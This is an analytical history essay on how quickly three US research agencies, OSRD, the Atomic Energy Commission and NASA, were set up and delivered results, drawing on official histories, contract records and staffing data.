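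About twenty scientists began radar research on 10 November 1940, several months before MIT and the government completed the contract. By December they had a primitive set on a roof at MIT, and in February 1941 the army asked for experimental sets for its planes. Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022) describes another set that, by May, could follow an aircraft automatically and keep a film camera pointed at it. This work led to the SCR-584, a radar for anti-aircraft guns, which was working as a complete system by April 1942.

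It seems more reasonable to date the first useful result to the first half of 1942, almost two years after Roosevelt approved NDRC and about a year and a half after the magnetron arrived. Baxter concedes that the armed services had not received a single microwave set when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Sets became available for hunting submarines and intercepting aircraft at night within a few months of the attack. The army's request of February 1941, eight months after Roosevelt's approval, could also count as the first useful result, but it was an order for experimental sets, which is weak evidence of use.

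Manufacturing was harder than the scientists had expected. They had planned to give companies a working model to copy, but few companies had made anything like it, and those few were busy with other war work. Manufacturers began sending engineers to the Radiation Laboratory to learn about a device and prepare the drawings. The laboratory and the company then built and tested prototypes before setting up a production line, and met often with the army or navy to agree on specifications and schedules. Later in the war, company engineers often worked on a project from the beginning, and the scientists followed it into the factory. Plans also changed. According to ibiblio, the first ten-centimetre radar developed for the P-70, an American night fighter, was mostly used to search for ships and submarines.

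By 1943 the basic technology was in good shape, and most of the laboratory's effort went into engineering, production and deployment. German submarines had sunk 117 Allied ships in November 1942. They sank nine in September and October 1943 combined, while aircraft with microwave radar destroyed 25 submarines. This suggests that dependable performance came in 1943, about three years after the founding decision. Radar was only one reason for the change. Bush also credited sonar, rockets, homing torpedoes and better depth charges with defeating the submarines, and the Allies were reading German naval messages.

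Before the war, people who worked on weapons generally assumed that a new one took at least four years to get from the first idea to mass production. Microwave radar took less time, but it built on a large existing capacity. Physicists already understood radio waves, the American army and navy had experimented with radar in the 1930s, and the magnetron had come from Britain. By 1945 the laboratory had about 3,500 staff and had developed more than 100 systems, and industry had produced $1.5 billion of radar to its designs.

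### Penicillin needed factories more than research

OSRD provided almost all the money for the Radiation Laboratory, which was a new institution. For penicillin, it worked with drug companies that paid for their own early production work. Scientists at Oxford had purified the drug in 1939 but could not make enough for human trials, and one of them, Howard Florey, went to the United States for help in 1941. The problem was mainly how to produce large amounts from mould. OSRD's medical committee persuaded reluctant companies to take this on, passed information between them, helped them avoid antitrust trouble and organised clinical trials. Another agency, the War Production Board, later recruited twenty firms to make penicillin on a large scale and helped them get equipment.

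In 1942 the companies were making about 40 million units of penicillin a month, enough for around 40 patients. In June 1944 they made 117.5 billion, enough for more than 100,000. OSRD had also paid for research on synthetic penicillin. Some scientists expected it to succeed within months, but it did not do so during the war. Parallel research usually protects against the failure of one method, but here it may have discouraged investment in the method that worked, because companies were allegedly slower to build plants that a synthetic drug could make obsolete.

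### What the contract records show

Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, collected OSRD's records of 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors. A few universities received much of the money.

| Contractor | Value of contracts | Share of OSRD research spending |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | $106.8 million | 23.1% |
| Caltech | $76.6 million | 16.6% |
| Harvard | $29.1 million | 6.3% |
| Ten largest university contractors | $284.0 million | 61.5% |
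| Western Electric, the largest company | $15.2 million | 3.3% |
| Ten largest company contractors | $57.8 million | 12.5% |

Gross and Sampat used these records to study the spending's long-run effect on American invention. They grouped patents by county and technology, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT and Harvard. For each group, they calculated the share of patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD-funded work. They then estimated how the yearly number of patents between 1930 and 1970 varied with this share, after accounting for permanent differences between the groups and changes that affected the whole country.

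Places that would later have high and low OSRD shares had similar patenting trends before the war, but diverged afterwards. Doubling the OSRD share was associated with about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. The effect was strongest in electronics, and it came entirely from the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. It was about the same size in places where the government later funded little invention as in places where it funded a lot. Gross and Sampat conclude that wartime research attracted companies and inventors, who then attracted others.

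OSRD did not choose its contractors at random, so the similar trends before the war are important evidence that the spending made a difference. But OSRD may still have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. The method also cannot distinguish new invention from invention that moved from one county to another.

The study compares places after the war, so it doesn't show whether the same scientists would have taken longer to produce radar under some other arrangement. Patents are also a poor guide to whether a weapon reached the troops in time.

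We can judge OSRD's speed only by dates and by comparisons with other countries. In early 1942 Japan created a Board of Technology modeled on OSRD. Its head reported to the prime minister but could not coordinate the research of the army and navy, whose chiefs answered only to the emperor. The two services gave small grants to individual scientists instead of contracts to universities, and often withheld information the scientists needed. Adjusting for low Japanese salaries, Baxter estimated that Japan's civilian research agencies had the equivalent of about $44 million a year, compared with the $39.6 million OSRD spent in 1941–42. Yet by 1945 Japanese radar research was three or four years behind.

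This suggests that OSRD's authority and its relations with the military mattered more than its organisation chart. But Japan also had much weaker industrial laboratories, and Baxter was writing OSRD's official history. Participants' claims about particular weapons also need care. Bush wrote that the proximity fuze, a tiny radio device that exploded a shell near its target, ended the V-1 flying bomb attack on London. MIT Lincoln Laboratory credits a radar from MIT, and Baxter credits a combination of three inventions.

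### Money for the leaders' own universities

Compton, Conant and Tolman came from the three universities that together received 46% of OSRD's research spending, and Bush had been vice-president of MIT. During the war Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia criticised OSRD for concentrating contracts in large companies and a handful of universities. He thought it was neglecting small firms, independent inventors and less famous universities, and that this slowed the development of technology. He also objected that companies could keep patents on inventions the public had paid for.

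OSRD's leaders had expected such criticism. They replied that they had to choose institutions that already had the people and facilities to do good work quickly. MIT had some microwave specialists, could attract more, and was close to an airport and the sea for tests. Compton feared the radar laboratory's effect on the campus, and the other committee members had to persuade him to host it. By 1945 the laboratory's staff came from 69 academic institutions, and only one MIT professor sat on its steering committee.

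Concentrating the work also had practical advantages. The chemists at first tried to leave researchers at their home universities, but the researchers could not meet often enough to keep up with one another, so the chemists set up several central laboratories. NDRC considered dividing the radar work among more universities but decided that this would be less efficient.

These are good reasons for having a few large laboratories, but they do not show that MIT, Caltech and Harvard were the best places for them. Gross and Sampat accept that Bush's and Compton's connections may have helped MIT. The rule of no gain and no loss was meant to keep universities from profiting directly, but it could not stop the laboratories from making the surrounding areas more attractive to companies and inventors for decades. Kilgore's claim that distributing the work more widely would have been faster is unproven,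 since OSRD never tried this on a comparable scale. The conflict of interest was real, but at least for radar, the results make it hard to argue that it led to a bad choice.

### Whether speed cost civilian control

Owens makes a different criticism in his study of the partnership between government and science that OSRD left behind. He argues that the methods that made OSRD fast also defeated Bush's plans for peacetime. Bush distrusted large bureaucracies and preferred to have private institutions do public work by agreement, an approach historians call associationalism. OSRD managed research from Washington and left contractors to carry it out, which let the government use private laboratories almost immediately. But other agencies could make similar arrangements, and after the war these multiplied with no civilian body in overall control.

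There were signs of this during the war. Leo Beranek, an acoustics expert on a project to improve the rooms from which navy ships directed combat, tried to keep the work free of bureaucratic complications, partly by sending reports to the navy without first getting approval from superiors in OSRD. Such shortcuts saved time, but they could leave a contractor working more closely with the military than with the civilians who were supposed to supervise the research. By the beginning of 1946 about a quarter of OSRD's remaining programme had passed to the armed services. Bush had warned a few weeks earlier that weapons research could turn into an "uncoordinated scramble between services".

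Bush defended OSRD in a 1968 foreword to Baxter's history, long before Owens wrote. He considered independence from military control its essential element, and argued that temporary staff can take chances that permanent officials cannot. His main example was the proximity fuze, which had seemed absurd because its delicate radio parts had to survive being fired from a gun. He believed the fuze would never have come through the usual military channels. But he was defending how OSRD worked in wartime, and Owens accepts that it worked quickly.

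According to Gross and Sampat's account of the post-war years, Bush and Kilgore both wanted a single civilian agency to fund research after the war, but they disagreed about its purpose and who should control it. President Truman insisted on appointing its director. Congress took five years to create the National Science Foundation, and by then the armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health had taken over much of the work. Civilian oversight might therefore have been stronger if Congress had acted in 1945, even with the same contracts. But the contracts made the delay more damaging, because the laboratories belonged to universities and companies, and another agency could take over a project by agreeing to pay for it.

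## Taking over laboratories that already work: the Atomic Energy Commission, 1947

By May 1943 OSRD had handed its work on the atomic bomb to the army's Manhattan Project. Under General Leslie Groves, the project spent about $2 billion on secret factories, laboratories and towns. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium 235, the rare kind of uranium that can explode, from the common kind. Three reactors at Hanford, Washington, turned uranium into plutonium, which can also explode. At Los Alamos, New Mexico, scientists directed by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer designed the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

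The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and plants on 1 January 1947. Unlike Bletchley Park and OSRD, it did not have to gather experts from scratch. Yet three months later its chairman told the president that the United States had no assembled atomic bombs.

### Civilian control and the transfer

Congress spent most of a year arguing over who should run the project in peacetime. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have allowed serving officers to head the new agency. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, and Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut proposed a civilian commission instead. Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan helped to find a compromise, under which civilians would run the programme but consult a Military Liaison Committee of army and navy officers. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act,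 which established the AEC, on 1 August 1946.

The Act made atomic energy a government monopoly under five full-time commissioners. (The commission began to promote and regulate a private nuclear power industry only after a second act, in 1954.) Truman named the commissioners on 28 October 1946. The chairman, David Lilienthal, was a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity and development agency. He told senators that he had no scientific background worth mentioning. Robert Bacher, a physicist from Los Alamos, was the only scientist among the five.

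The argument about military control continued after the Act. The Senate did not confirm the commissioners until 9 April 1947, and some senators accused Lilienthal of communist sympathies. Until the vote, the commissioners could give their own agency only occasional attention, according to *Atomic Shield*, the second volume of the commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972). By July Congress was considering six bills to reorganise the commission, and some of their supporters wanted to return the whole programme to the army.

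The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Initial Report of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1947) listed the main sites for Congress.

| Site | Operator | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Tennessee Eastman; Carbide and Carbon Chemicals; Monsanto | Separating uranium 235; nuclear research |
| Hanford, Washington | General Electric | Making plutonium |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | University of California | Designing weapons |
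| Argonne, Chicago | University of Chicago | Reactor research |
| Radiation Laboratory, Berkeley | University of California | Nuclear physics |
| Brookhaven, Long Island | A group of nine universities | General research (under construction) |
| Knolls, Schenectady, New York | General Electric | Power reactors (under construction) |
| Miamisburg, Ohio | Monsanto | Bomb components (under construction) |

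Hewlett and Duncan count more than 2,000 military staff, 4,000 civilian government employees and 38,000 contractor employees at the transfer. For December 1946, the commission reported more than 5,000 direct employees, military and civilian, and more than 50,000 contractor employees. Job cuts may explain some of the gap between the contractor figures, since Groves had told the commissioners that month that one Oak Ridge plant could manage with far fewer people. On either count, contractors employed more than 85% of the workforce.

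Truman's transfer order covered the bombs, plants, patents, records and contracts, along with the army's civilian staff. Lilienthal promised these employees that they would keep their grade and salary, in a welcome message that the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge has republished. Military staff stayed on loan, and Hewlett and Duncan judge that the programme would have collapsed without them. The commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, was 36 and had been Vannevar Bush's assistant at OSRD. Apart from the army's people, he had about a dozen employees in Washington.

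### Los Alamos and the missing bombs

Most of the well-known scientists had left Los Alamos in 1945, many of them for universities. Those who remained lived in temporary wartime housing on largely unpaved streets and did not know whether the laboratory would survive. The army kept the project's laboratories going with modest short-term work but was reluctant to commit to more while Congress decided who would own them. Even in July 1947, only about 1,200 people worked for the University of California at Los Alamos. Another 3,300 worked for a company that ran the town, maintained its houses and did the laboratory's purchasing.

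Making a bomb also depended on work at several other sites. In the design used at Nagasaki, shaped blocks of high explosive squeezed a ball of plutonium, and a small initiator released neutrons to start the chain reaction. The navy cast the explosives at Inyokern, California, where producing acceptable ones had taken months of failed attempts. Monsanto made the initiators in temporary buildings at Dayton, Ohio. The initiators contained polonium, which loses half its radioactivity in about twenty weeks, so the commission had to keep replacing them just to keep existing bombs usable.

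On 3 April 1947 the commissioners gave Truman a short written report on what they had found. They considered the number of bombs so secret that they left it blank, and Lilienthal said it aloud. There were probably enough parts for about seven. None of the bombs was assembled, the civilian teams that used to assemble them had broken up, and the military teams due to replace them had not finished training. Lilienthal thought Truman looked grim and grey.

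The lack of assembled bombs was less alarming than it sounded. A bomb of this type could stay ready for only a few days, partly because its batteries ran down, so nobody would have stored it assembled. The shortage of trained people was more serious, but Groves disputed it. At a meeting on 30 April he said that an army battalion in New Mexico had been ready to assemble the explosive charges since mid-December. Both sides had an interest in their version, since Groves was defending his record and a new commission could expect more money and patience if it had inherited a mess. But the initiators and explosives were undoubtedly scarce, which limited how many bombs even a trained battalion could assemble.

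### Hanford's reactors wear out

At Hanford, running the reactors had made their graphite blocks swell, which bent the tubes that held the uranium and carried the cooling water. If this continued, all three reactors might be unusable within a few years. The army had shut down the oldest one in early 1946 to preserve it and was running the other two at reduced power, so plutonium output was a fraction of the wartime rate.

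The chemical plants at Hanford also wasted uranium. They extracted the plutonium from the used fuel and sent the remaining uranium, mixed with radioactive waste, into underground tanks. This had been acceptable during the war, when speed mattered more. By 1947 the United States depended mainly on one mine in the Belgian Congo for its uranium. The mine's upper levels were about to run out, and the United States had agreed in 1946 to share the ore equally with Britain. Chemists had outlined a better process, called Redox, that would recover both metals, but the army had been reluctant to pay for research that would help only after the war.

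General Electric ran Hanford but was more interested in nuclear power. Groves had promised the company a new laboratory at Schenectady when it agreed to take over Hanford in 1946. Walter Williams, an engineer who had run production for Groves and was now the commission's director of production, went to see the company's plans in March 1947. He found that the company planned to start with housing and waste tanks at Hanford, which would barely maintain existing output, while the Schenectady laboratory would cost over $40 million. The following month the commission told General Electric to concentrate on Redox and new reactors, and limited the Schenectady laboratory to $20 million.

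Williams's rejection of the company's plan is a good example of in-house competence. He could reject it because he had learned how the plants worked while working for the army. But there was still no good plan to replace it. When Williams visited Hanford in July, the company had about 30 of the 800 technical and advisory staff it needed for construction, and had placed no more than 1% of the purchase orders. There was housing for 5,000 of the expected 23,000 construction workers. Williams concluded that General Electric could not both run the site and rebuild it, and he wanted experienced construction firms and a strong government manager there. The first of the new reactors started up in October 1949.

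### Advisers with more authority than the commission

In early 1947 the commission's best source of technical judgement was its General Advisory Committee. In December 1946 Truman had appointed the nine members the Act provided for, and they chose Oppenheimer as chairman. James Conant, Enrico Fermi, Isidor Rabi and Glenn Seaborg were also members, and all nine had taken part in the wartime project. The committee met for a few days every two months or so.

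The committee's main contribution was to set priorities. In February Oppenheimer argued for giving reactors as much priority as weapons, because a working power reactor might change the public's view of atomic energy. Fermi replied that the international situation made weapons more urgent, and most of the others agreed. By the end of March the committee had ranked reviving weapons work at Los Alamos first, followed by Redox and then the new reactors at Hanford. It wanted to suspend work on an early power reactor at Oak Ridge until scientists had done more basic research. Wilson and Williams had reached similar conclusions about production, but the committee's support made it easier for them to refuse what General Electric wanted.

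The committee's influence also caused trouble. On 8 April James Fisk, the commission's director of research, proposed building a powerful research reactor at Oak Ridge. The commissioners were inclined to accept, but changed their minds two days later after Conant and Oppenheimer objected. On 6 May Wilson telephoned Conant, who now thought the commission had to agree to Oak Ridge to avoid losing Monsanto, and the commissioners reversed themselves again. This came close to what the Bell Report would later call de facto technical decisionmaking. The advisers knew more than the officials, but they were not responsible for running the laboratories and did not have to deal with the staff whose work they were moving.

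The advisers could also have a stake in what they recommended. Some scientists at Oak Ridge feared that Rabi and other strong figures associated with Brookhaven would dominate if the two laboratories merged. In May, Rabi urged the commission to build the reactor at Brookhaven, which was run by a group that included his own university, Columbia.

To depend less on these advisers, the commission needed its own staff, but hiring was slow. The Act let it pay more than ordinary civil service rates, and its chief lawyer earned $4,000 a year more than an assistant attorney general, which annoyed several senators. The Act also required the FBI to investigate every new employee, and the checks soon took six weeks or more. By mid-May the commission had a permanent manager at only one of its five main field offices.

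### Contractors who could leave

Most of the AEC's research took place in laboratories that the government owned and paid for but that a university or company ran under contract. OSRD, by contrast, had mainly bought research from institutions that kept their own buildings and staff. Groves had used contractors to run government plants because he needed thousands of skilled people at once, and the contractors already employed many of them. Only a small group of officers at each site administered the contract and checked the work.

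The Act allowed the commission to run everything with its own employees, but the commissioners decided against this before the transfer. They had enough problems without reorganising the whole system, and Lilienthal believed from his experience in Tennessee that a Washington headquarters should leave as many decisions as possible to people on the spot. Keeping the existing contractors had an advantage in a takeover, because a laboratory could change owners while its staff kept the same employer, although that employer could also decide to leave.

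Monsanto had run the Clinton Laboratories, the research centre at Oak Ridge, since the summer of 1946. The physicist John Manley visited in February 1947 and found three groups working at cross purposes. The original scientists wanted to return to basic physics, Monsanto's engineers were trying to build a power reactor, and the government officers were applying wartime rules because nobody had given them new ones. In March Williams stopped an experiment with uranium 235 because the laboratory had not first sent Washington a written plan. Groves had imposed this rule after a fatal accident at Los Alamos. Eugene Wigner, the scientist in charge, thought the rule had lapsed and told Williams that he took orders from Monsanto. It took Wigner two weeks to get permission.

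Monsanto would stay at Clinton only if it got the new research reactor. When the commission agreed, the company asked to build the reactor near its own offices in Dayton or St Louis. It probably had General Electric's laboratory at Schenectady in mind, and the commission did not want to make a second bargain of that kind. On 22 May Monsanto announced that it would withdraw from Clinton. Someone suggested asking the chemical company du Pont, which had built Hanford, to take over. Lilienthal thought the commission would have to beg, and would end up as part of du Pont.

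The commission then turned to the University of Chicago, which tried for months to put together a management team but failed. Just after Christmas, the commission chose Carbide, which already ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, to run the laboratory, and moved the laboratory's reactor work to Argonne. The scientists were furious, and some of them sang a rude song at a New Year's Eve party about Fisk stealing their reactors.

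Oppenheimer had said in March that "Clinton will not live even if it is built up", but the laboratory became Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1948 and is still operating. The uranium plants a few miles away had run very well under Carbide throughout 1947. The same form of contract therefore worked well for a plant with a settled product and badly for a laboratory whose purpose was in doubt, because a contractor could supply managers and engineers but could not decide the laboratory's purpose for the government.

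### Bradbury and the Sandstone tests

Los Alamos had more continuity. Norris Bradbury, a physicist who had served there as a naval officer, succeeded Oppenheimer as director in 1945. Some members of the advisory committee doubted that he had the stature for the job and assumed he was temporary, but he behaved as though he were staying. In November 1946 he sent a full research plan to the new commission, where only Bacher understood weapons well enough to assess it.

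In January 1947 Bradbury described nine ideas for getting a bigger explosion from the same material or making better use of uranium 235. The second aim was important because Oak Ridge was producing uranium 235 reliably, while plutonium production at Hanford was in doubt. The only wartime bomb to use uranium 235, the one dropped on Hiroshima, had been extremely inefficient. Bradbury also wanted to test the bombs going into the stockpile, since small changes in manufacture might have made them less reliable. The explosions at Nagasaki and at Bikini Atoll, where the navy had tested the effects of bombs on ships in 1946, had produced little useful data about the weapons themselves.

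Four members of the advisory committee, including Oppenheimer and Conant, went to Los Alamos at the beginning of April and agreed with Bradbury on what to test. This gave the laboratory a clear goal and a deadline. Truman approved the tests on 27 June. By that summer the scientists' morale had improved, and Bacher was impressed by their work on the new designs, although their families were still waiting for decent houses.

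The tests, called Sandstone, took place at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific in April and May 1948. All three bombs worked. The most powerful had the force of about 49,000 tons of TNT, more than twice that of the Nagasaki bomb. The new designs used less of the scarce nuclear material for an explosion of a given size, so the commission could make more bombs without waiting for new reactors.

Sandstone came about 20 months after the Act and 15 months after the transfer. It showed that Los Alamos could again design a new weapon that worked, but it was still a demonstration with a few specially prepared devices. According to figures declassified later, the stockpile grew from 13 bombs in mid-1947 to 50 a year later. These were bombs of the wartime type, so most of the increase must have come from better supplies of parts rather than from the new designs. The first bombs designed for factory production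 entered the stockpile in 1949, so dependable performance seems to date from that year, about three years after the founding decision.

### Rescue or inheritance

Lilienthal's supporters could argue that the commission saved a system that was falling apart. The reactors were wearing out, the ore was running short and Los Alamos had lost its best-known people. Within six months of taking over, the commission had gone beyond keeping the plants running by ordering new reactors, putting money into Redox and obtaining the president's approval for weapons tests.

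However, almost everything the Commission used had come from the army. Bradbury was already in charge at Los Alamos and had his plans ready. Groves had approved the expansion at Inyokern in October 1946. Williams had worked for Groves, and the advisers who set the priorities had all learned the subject during the war. Even the decay was partly due to politics, because the army could not make long-term commitments while Congress was debating whether to take the programme away from it. With a secure mandate, the army might have ordered much the same repairs, possibly sooner. But Groves wanted to limit work on the new reactors to engineering studies until there was enough ore to supply them.

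The surviving accounts probably favour the commission somewhat. Hewlett and Anderson (1962), in *The New World, 1939-1946*, and Hewlett and Duncan, in the volume that followed, wrote as its official historians. *Hewlett and Duncan 1969*, a note on the nuclear history website The President and the Bomb, recommends treating their work as a "first draft", since by Hewlett's account officials could change it. Hewlett and Duncan say in their preface that the commission required changes only to protect classified information. They do not hide its mistakes, and their account of Oak Ridge is quite unflattering.

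The inheritance better explains the speed. A government starting in August 1946 without the plants, the scientists' wartime experience or a working bomb design could not have tested three improved bombs in the spring of 1948, since the Manhattan Project had needed about three years and far more money to produce its first. But the inheritance was losing value every month. The commission itself contributed by deciding what the laboratories were for and committing money for years ahead, which the army had been unwilling to do. It did this at Los Alamos by April 1947, and the laboratory recovered in about a year. At Clinton it kept changing its mind until December, and the laboratory lost its contractor and its reactor programme.

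## Building a new agency around an old one: NASA, 1958

When NASA opened on 1 October 1958, it took over the working laboratories of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which Vannevar Bush had chaired in 1940. The Atomic Energy Commission had also taken over laboratories, whose staff already knew how to make bombs. The NACA staff mostly did research on aircraft, but NASA's job was to get rockets and spacecraft designed, built and flown.

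### From Sputnik to the founding decision

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, the United States had no single space programme. The army, navy and air force were each developing missiles. Vanguard, a small navy project with low priority and little money, was preparing a scientific satellite. The Soviet Union launched a second Sputnik a month later, six times as heavy and carrying a dog. Vanguard's first attempt to launch a satellite failed on 6 December. The army launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958, using a rocket from Wernher von Braun's team in Huntsville, Alabama, which included German engineers who had built the V-2 missile.

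President Eisenhower was at first inclined to leave space to the Defense Department. Kraemer's *Organizing for Exploration* reproduces the notes of a meeting on 4 February at which Eisenhower worried about duplication and cost. He said he would rather have a good missile than hit the Moon, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon". But members of Congress had already introduced bills, including one to give much of the programme to the Atomic Energy Commission. Eisenhower needed an alternative, and on 4 February he also announced that his science adviser, James Killian, would work one out.

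On 5 March Eisenhower approved a joint memorandum from the budget director, the chairman of his committee on government organisation, and Killian, proposing to build the civilian space programme on the NACA. Killian later called this approval the conclusive act, according to Robert Rosholt's official administrative history, which NASA (2023) has put online. The approval is therefore the best starting point for measuring how quickly NASA was set up.

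### Why the NACA

The NACA began in 1915 with $5,000 and one clerk. By 1958 it had about 8,000 staff, a budget of about $100 million and three large laboratories: Langley in Virginia, Ames in California and Lewis in Ohio. An unpaid committee of 17 governed it, and about 450 people from government, companies and universities sat on its technical committees.

Killian and his colleagues argued that the NACA could start quickly because it already had engineers and test facilities. It was civilian but worked well with the armed forces. Its research had also been moving towards space, notably with the X-15 rocket plane. The NACA classed 40 to 50% of its work as space-related, although this came to less than $35 million a year. If another agency got the space programme, the NACA would probably lose its best people.

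The alternatives had larger drawbacks. The Defense Department had most of the country's rocket engineers, but it was busy with missiles, and the programme would look military if the department ran it. The Atomic Energy Commission knew about nuclear engines but little else about spacecraft. Congress was unlikely to approve a new department of science in time.

The NACA's main weakness was that it spent almost all its money on its own staff. Vanguard, which was not considered a large project, cost $110 million, more than the NACA spent in a year. The NACA was also cautious, and proud of returning part of its budget to the Treasury. Killian had warned in December that too large a programme might make the NACA less effective. By March he and his colleagues thought new legal powers could deal with most of these problems.

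The NACA's director, the physicist Hugh Dryden, asked younger managers for their views at a dinner in December 1957. He didn't invite their immediate superiors, so that they could speak freely, and they overwhelmingly favoured moving into space. But the plan he published in January would have divided the programme among existing organisations, with the NACA still concentrating on research. In February the NACA estimated that it would need 17,000 staff and $180 million a year within three years. The staffing estimate was almost exactly right, but the budget estimate was far too low. In 1961 NASA had 17,500 employees and a budget of $964 million. The NACA had planned for a larger version of itself, but NASA spent most of its money on work by other organisations.

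### What the Space Act provided

The Bureau of the Budget led the drafting of the bill, which Eisenhower sent to Congress on 2 April. The NACA's leaders wanted to keep a governing committee to protect researchers from politics, but the bureau insisted on a single head who reported to the president. Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July, less than five months after the founding decision.

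The Act let NASA's administrator hire up to 260 people outside the civil service pay scales and start new scientists and engineers two grades higher than usual. It also let the president move space work from other agencies to NASA for four years. Until the end of 1958 the president only had to inform Congress of a transfer, but after that Congress had 60 days to block it.

Dryden was the obvious candidate for administrator, but on 1 August he told a House committee that he did not want to spend huge sums on a crash programme with uncertain results. Some members thought this too timid. Several other people turned the job down before Eisenhower offered it to Keith Glennan, a Republican who was president of the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland and had been a member of the Atomic Energy Commission. Glennan insisted on having Dryden as his deputy, according to NASA's anniversary article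 *65 Years Ago*. The Senate confirmed both men on 15 August, a week after Eisenhower chose them, whereas the first atomic energy commissioners had waited more than five months for confirmation.

On its first day, NASA was almost identical to the NACA, with the same staff at the same desks. But Glennan could already sign contracts, offer higher salaries and ask the president for other agencies' projects. Eisenhower also transferred $117 million from the Defense Department that day, which more than doubled the money available. Within about a week, Glennan had approved a project to put an American in space, later called Mercury.

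*Birth of NASA* points out that the Act did not settle who would run human spaceflight. In May the Defense Department had persuaded the NACA's negotiators to let it keep this work, along with a very powerful rocket engine. The new budget director, Maurice Stans, complained to Eisenhower that this contradicted his instructions, and Eisenhower had the two sides consult Stans's bureau and Killian before agreeing to anything. Both projects eventually went to NASA. The Act had given NASA the power to receive them, but the transfer also required a president willing to overrule the military.

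### Vanguard, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and von Braun

Vanguard was the easiest transfer because everyone had expected it. NASA took legal control on 1 October but immediately asked the Naval Research Laboratory to keep running the project. About 150 people moved to NASA on 30 November, keeping the same jobs and salaries. They stayed in the navy's buildings until NASA's new Goddard centre in Maryland was ready. Another 46 scientists from the laboratory followed in December.

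The army was much less willing to give up its people. On 14 October Glennan asked for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and about half of von Braun's division. JPL belonged to the army, but the California Institute of Technology ran it under contract. JPL and von Braun's team had built and launched Explorer 1. The army replied that splitting von Braun's team would ruin it and that most of the team's work was for the battlefield. It also leaked the dispute to the *Baltimore Sun*. The National Aeronautics and Space Council, which Eisenhower chaired, then arranged a compromise. An executive order of 3 December transferred JPL to NASA at the end of the month. Von Braun's team stayed with the army but agreed to work for NASA when military projects allowed.

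Von Braun's team joined NASA on 1 July 1960, bringing 5,367 civil servants and the large Saturn rocket. The team became the core of the Marshall Space Flight Center. Glennan had hoped to complete the transfer within weeks, but it took 21 months, even though NASA had a statute, money and the president's support.

A formal transfer also did not guarantee cooperation. JPL's managers had expected to lead America's exploration of space, but NASA's headquarters planned a smaller role for them. In March 1959 JPL's director, William Pickering, complained in a letter to Glennan that headquarters interfered in technical details and would not let JPL negotiate with the company that was to build its Vega rocket. He wrote that negotiations with the army had gone better. NASA cancelled Vega in December in favour of an air force design.

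### Learning to run large projects

Dryden began preparing for the new work months before NASA opened. In spring 1958 he brought Abe Silverstein, an engineer and second in command at the Lewis laboratory, to Washington. Silverstein and his colleagues decided which spacecraft to build first, estimated their cost and planned the Goddard centre. Dryden wanted to keep spaceflight separate from research, so each had its own branch at headquarters.

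The NACA had never managed a project like Mercury, but its research had taught its engineers enough to tell a company what to build. Engineers at Langley had studied human spaceflight since 1952. NASA's anniversary article *65 Years Ago* describes how they finished the specifications for a one-person capsule on 14 November 1958, only nine days after NASA formally set up their team. They sent the specifications to 20 companies and chose McDonnell Aircraft on 9 January 1959. The first capsule arrived on 1 April 1960.

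Headquarters needed more change. It had only about 170 employees, roughly 30 of them aeronautical specialists, and had left the laboratories largely to run themselves. In October 1958 Glennan hired the consultants McKinsey & Company to advise on its organisation. He had already decided to appoint a general manager, as the Atomic Energy Commission had done, so that he and Dryden would have time for Congress and the Defense Department. Almost everyone at NASA opposed the extra layer of management, as did McKinsey's lead consultant until Glennan persuaded him otherwise. Rosholt, writing in the 1960s, thought Glennan had been right about the general manager but was less sure about his handling of finance. A committee of NACA officials had warned that the old system could not keep track of spending by independent laboratories, and wanted a comptroller reporting directly to the administrator. Glennan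 put finance under his director of business administration instead, and finance remained a weak point.

As the projects grew, NASA brought in people who had already run large ones. By 1963 it had about 180 military officers on loan, most of them from the navy and air force. General Samuel Phillips, who had managed the air force's Minuteman missile, became director of Apollo, the programme to land people on the Moon. NASA made one project manager responsible for each major piece of hardware, from its design to its performance in flight. The contractors appointed managers to match, so that engineers on both sides knew whom to call about a problem. NASA reorganised itself in 1961, 1963 and 1965. Crawley and Kloman (1972) consider such experiments essential in an agency doing work nobody had done before.

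### Contractors and the staff to judge them

Glennan, like Eisenhower, preferred to use private companies where possible. He also had a practical reason to do so, since most people with experience building missiles worked for military contractors. In 1959 NASA got permission to use the armed forces' purchasing rules, which did not require it to give research work to the lowest bidder. The wartime research contract had worked similarly. Glennan knew that his choices would set a precedent, and commissioned a review from McKinsey, *An Evaluation of NASA's Contracting Policies, Organization, and Performance* (1960).

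NASA has usually spent 80 to 90% of its budget on contracts. Its own workforce roughly doubled between 1961 and 1965, but the number of people working for its contractors grew more than sixfold, according to figures from Kraemer.

| Year | NASA staff | Contractor staff | Contractor staff per NASA employee | Budget for the fiscal year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 10,200 | 36,500 | 3.6 | about $0.5 billion |
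| 1961 | 17,500 | 57,000 | 3.3 | $0.96 billion |
| 1962 | 23,700 | 115,500 | 4.9 | $1.83 billion |
| 1963 | 29,900 | 218,400 | 7.3 | $3.67 billion |
| 1964 | 32,500 | 347,100 | 10.7 | $5.10 billion |
| 1965 | 34,300 | 376,700 | 11.0 | $5.25 billion |

Most of this growth followed President Kennedy's decision in May 1961 to send people to the Moon. But NASA's short history of its origins maintains that the organisation and technical programmes behind the agency's achievements in the 1960s were in place before Kennedy took office. For example, by mid-December 1958 NASA had chosen a company to develop the main engine of the future Moon rocket.

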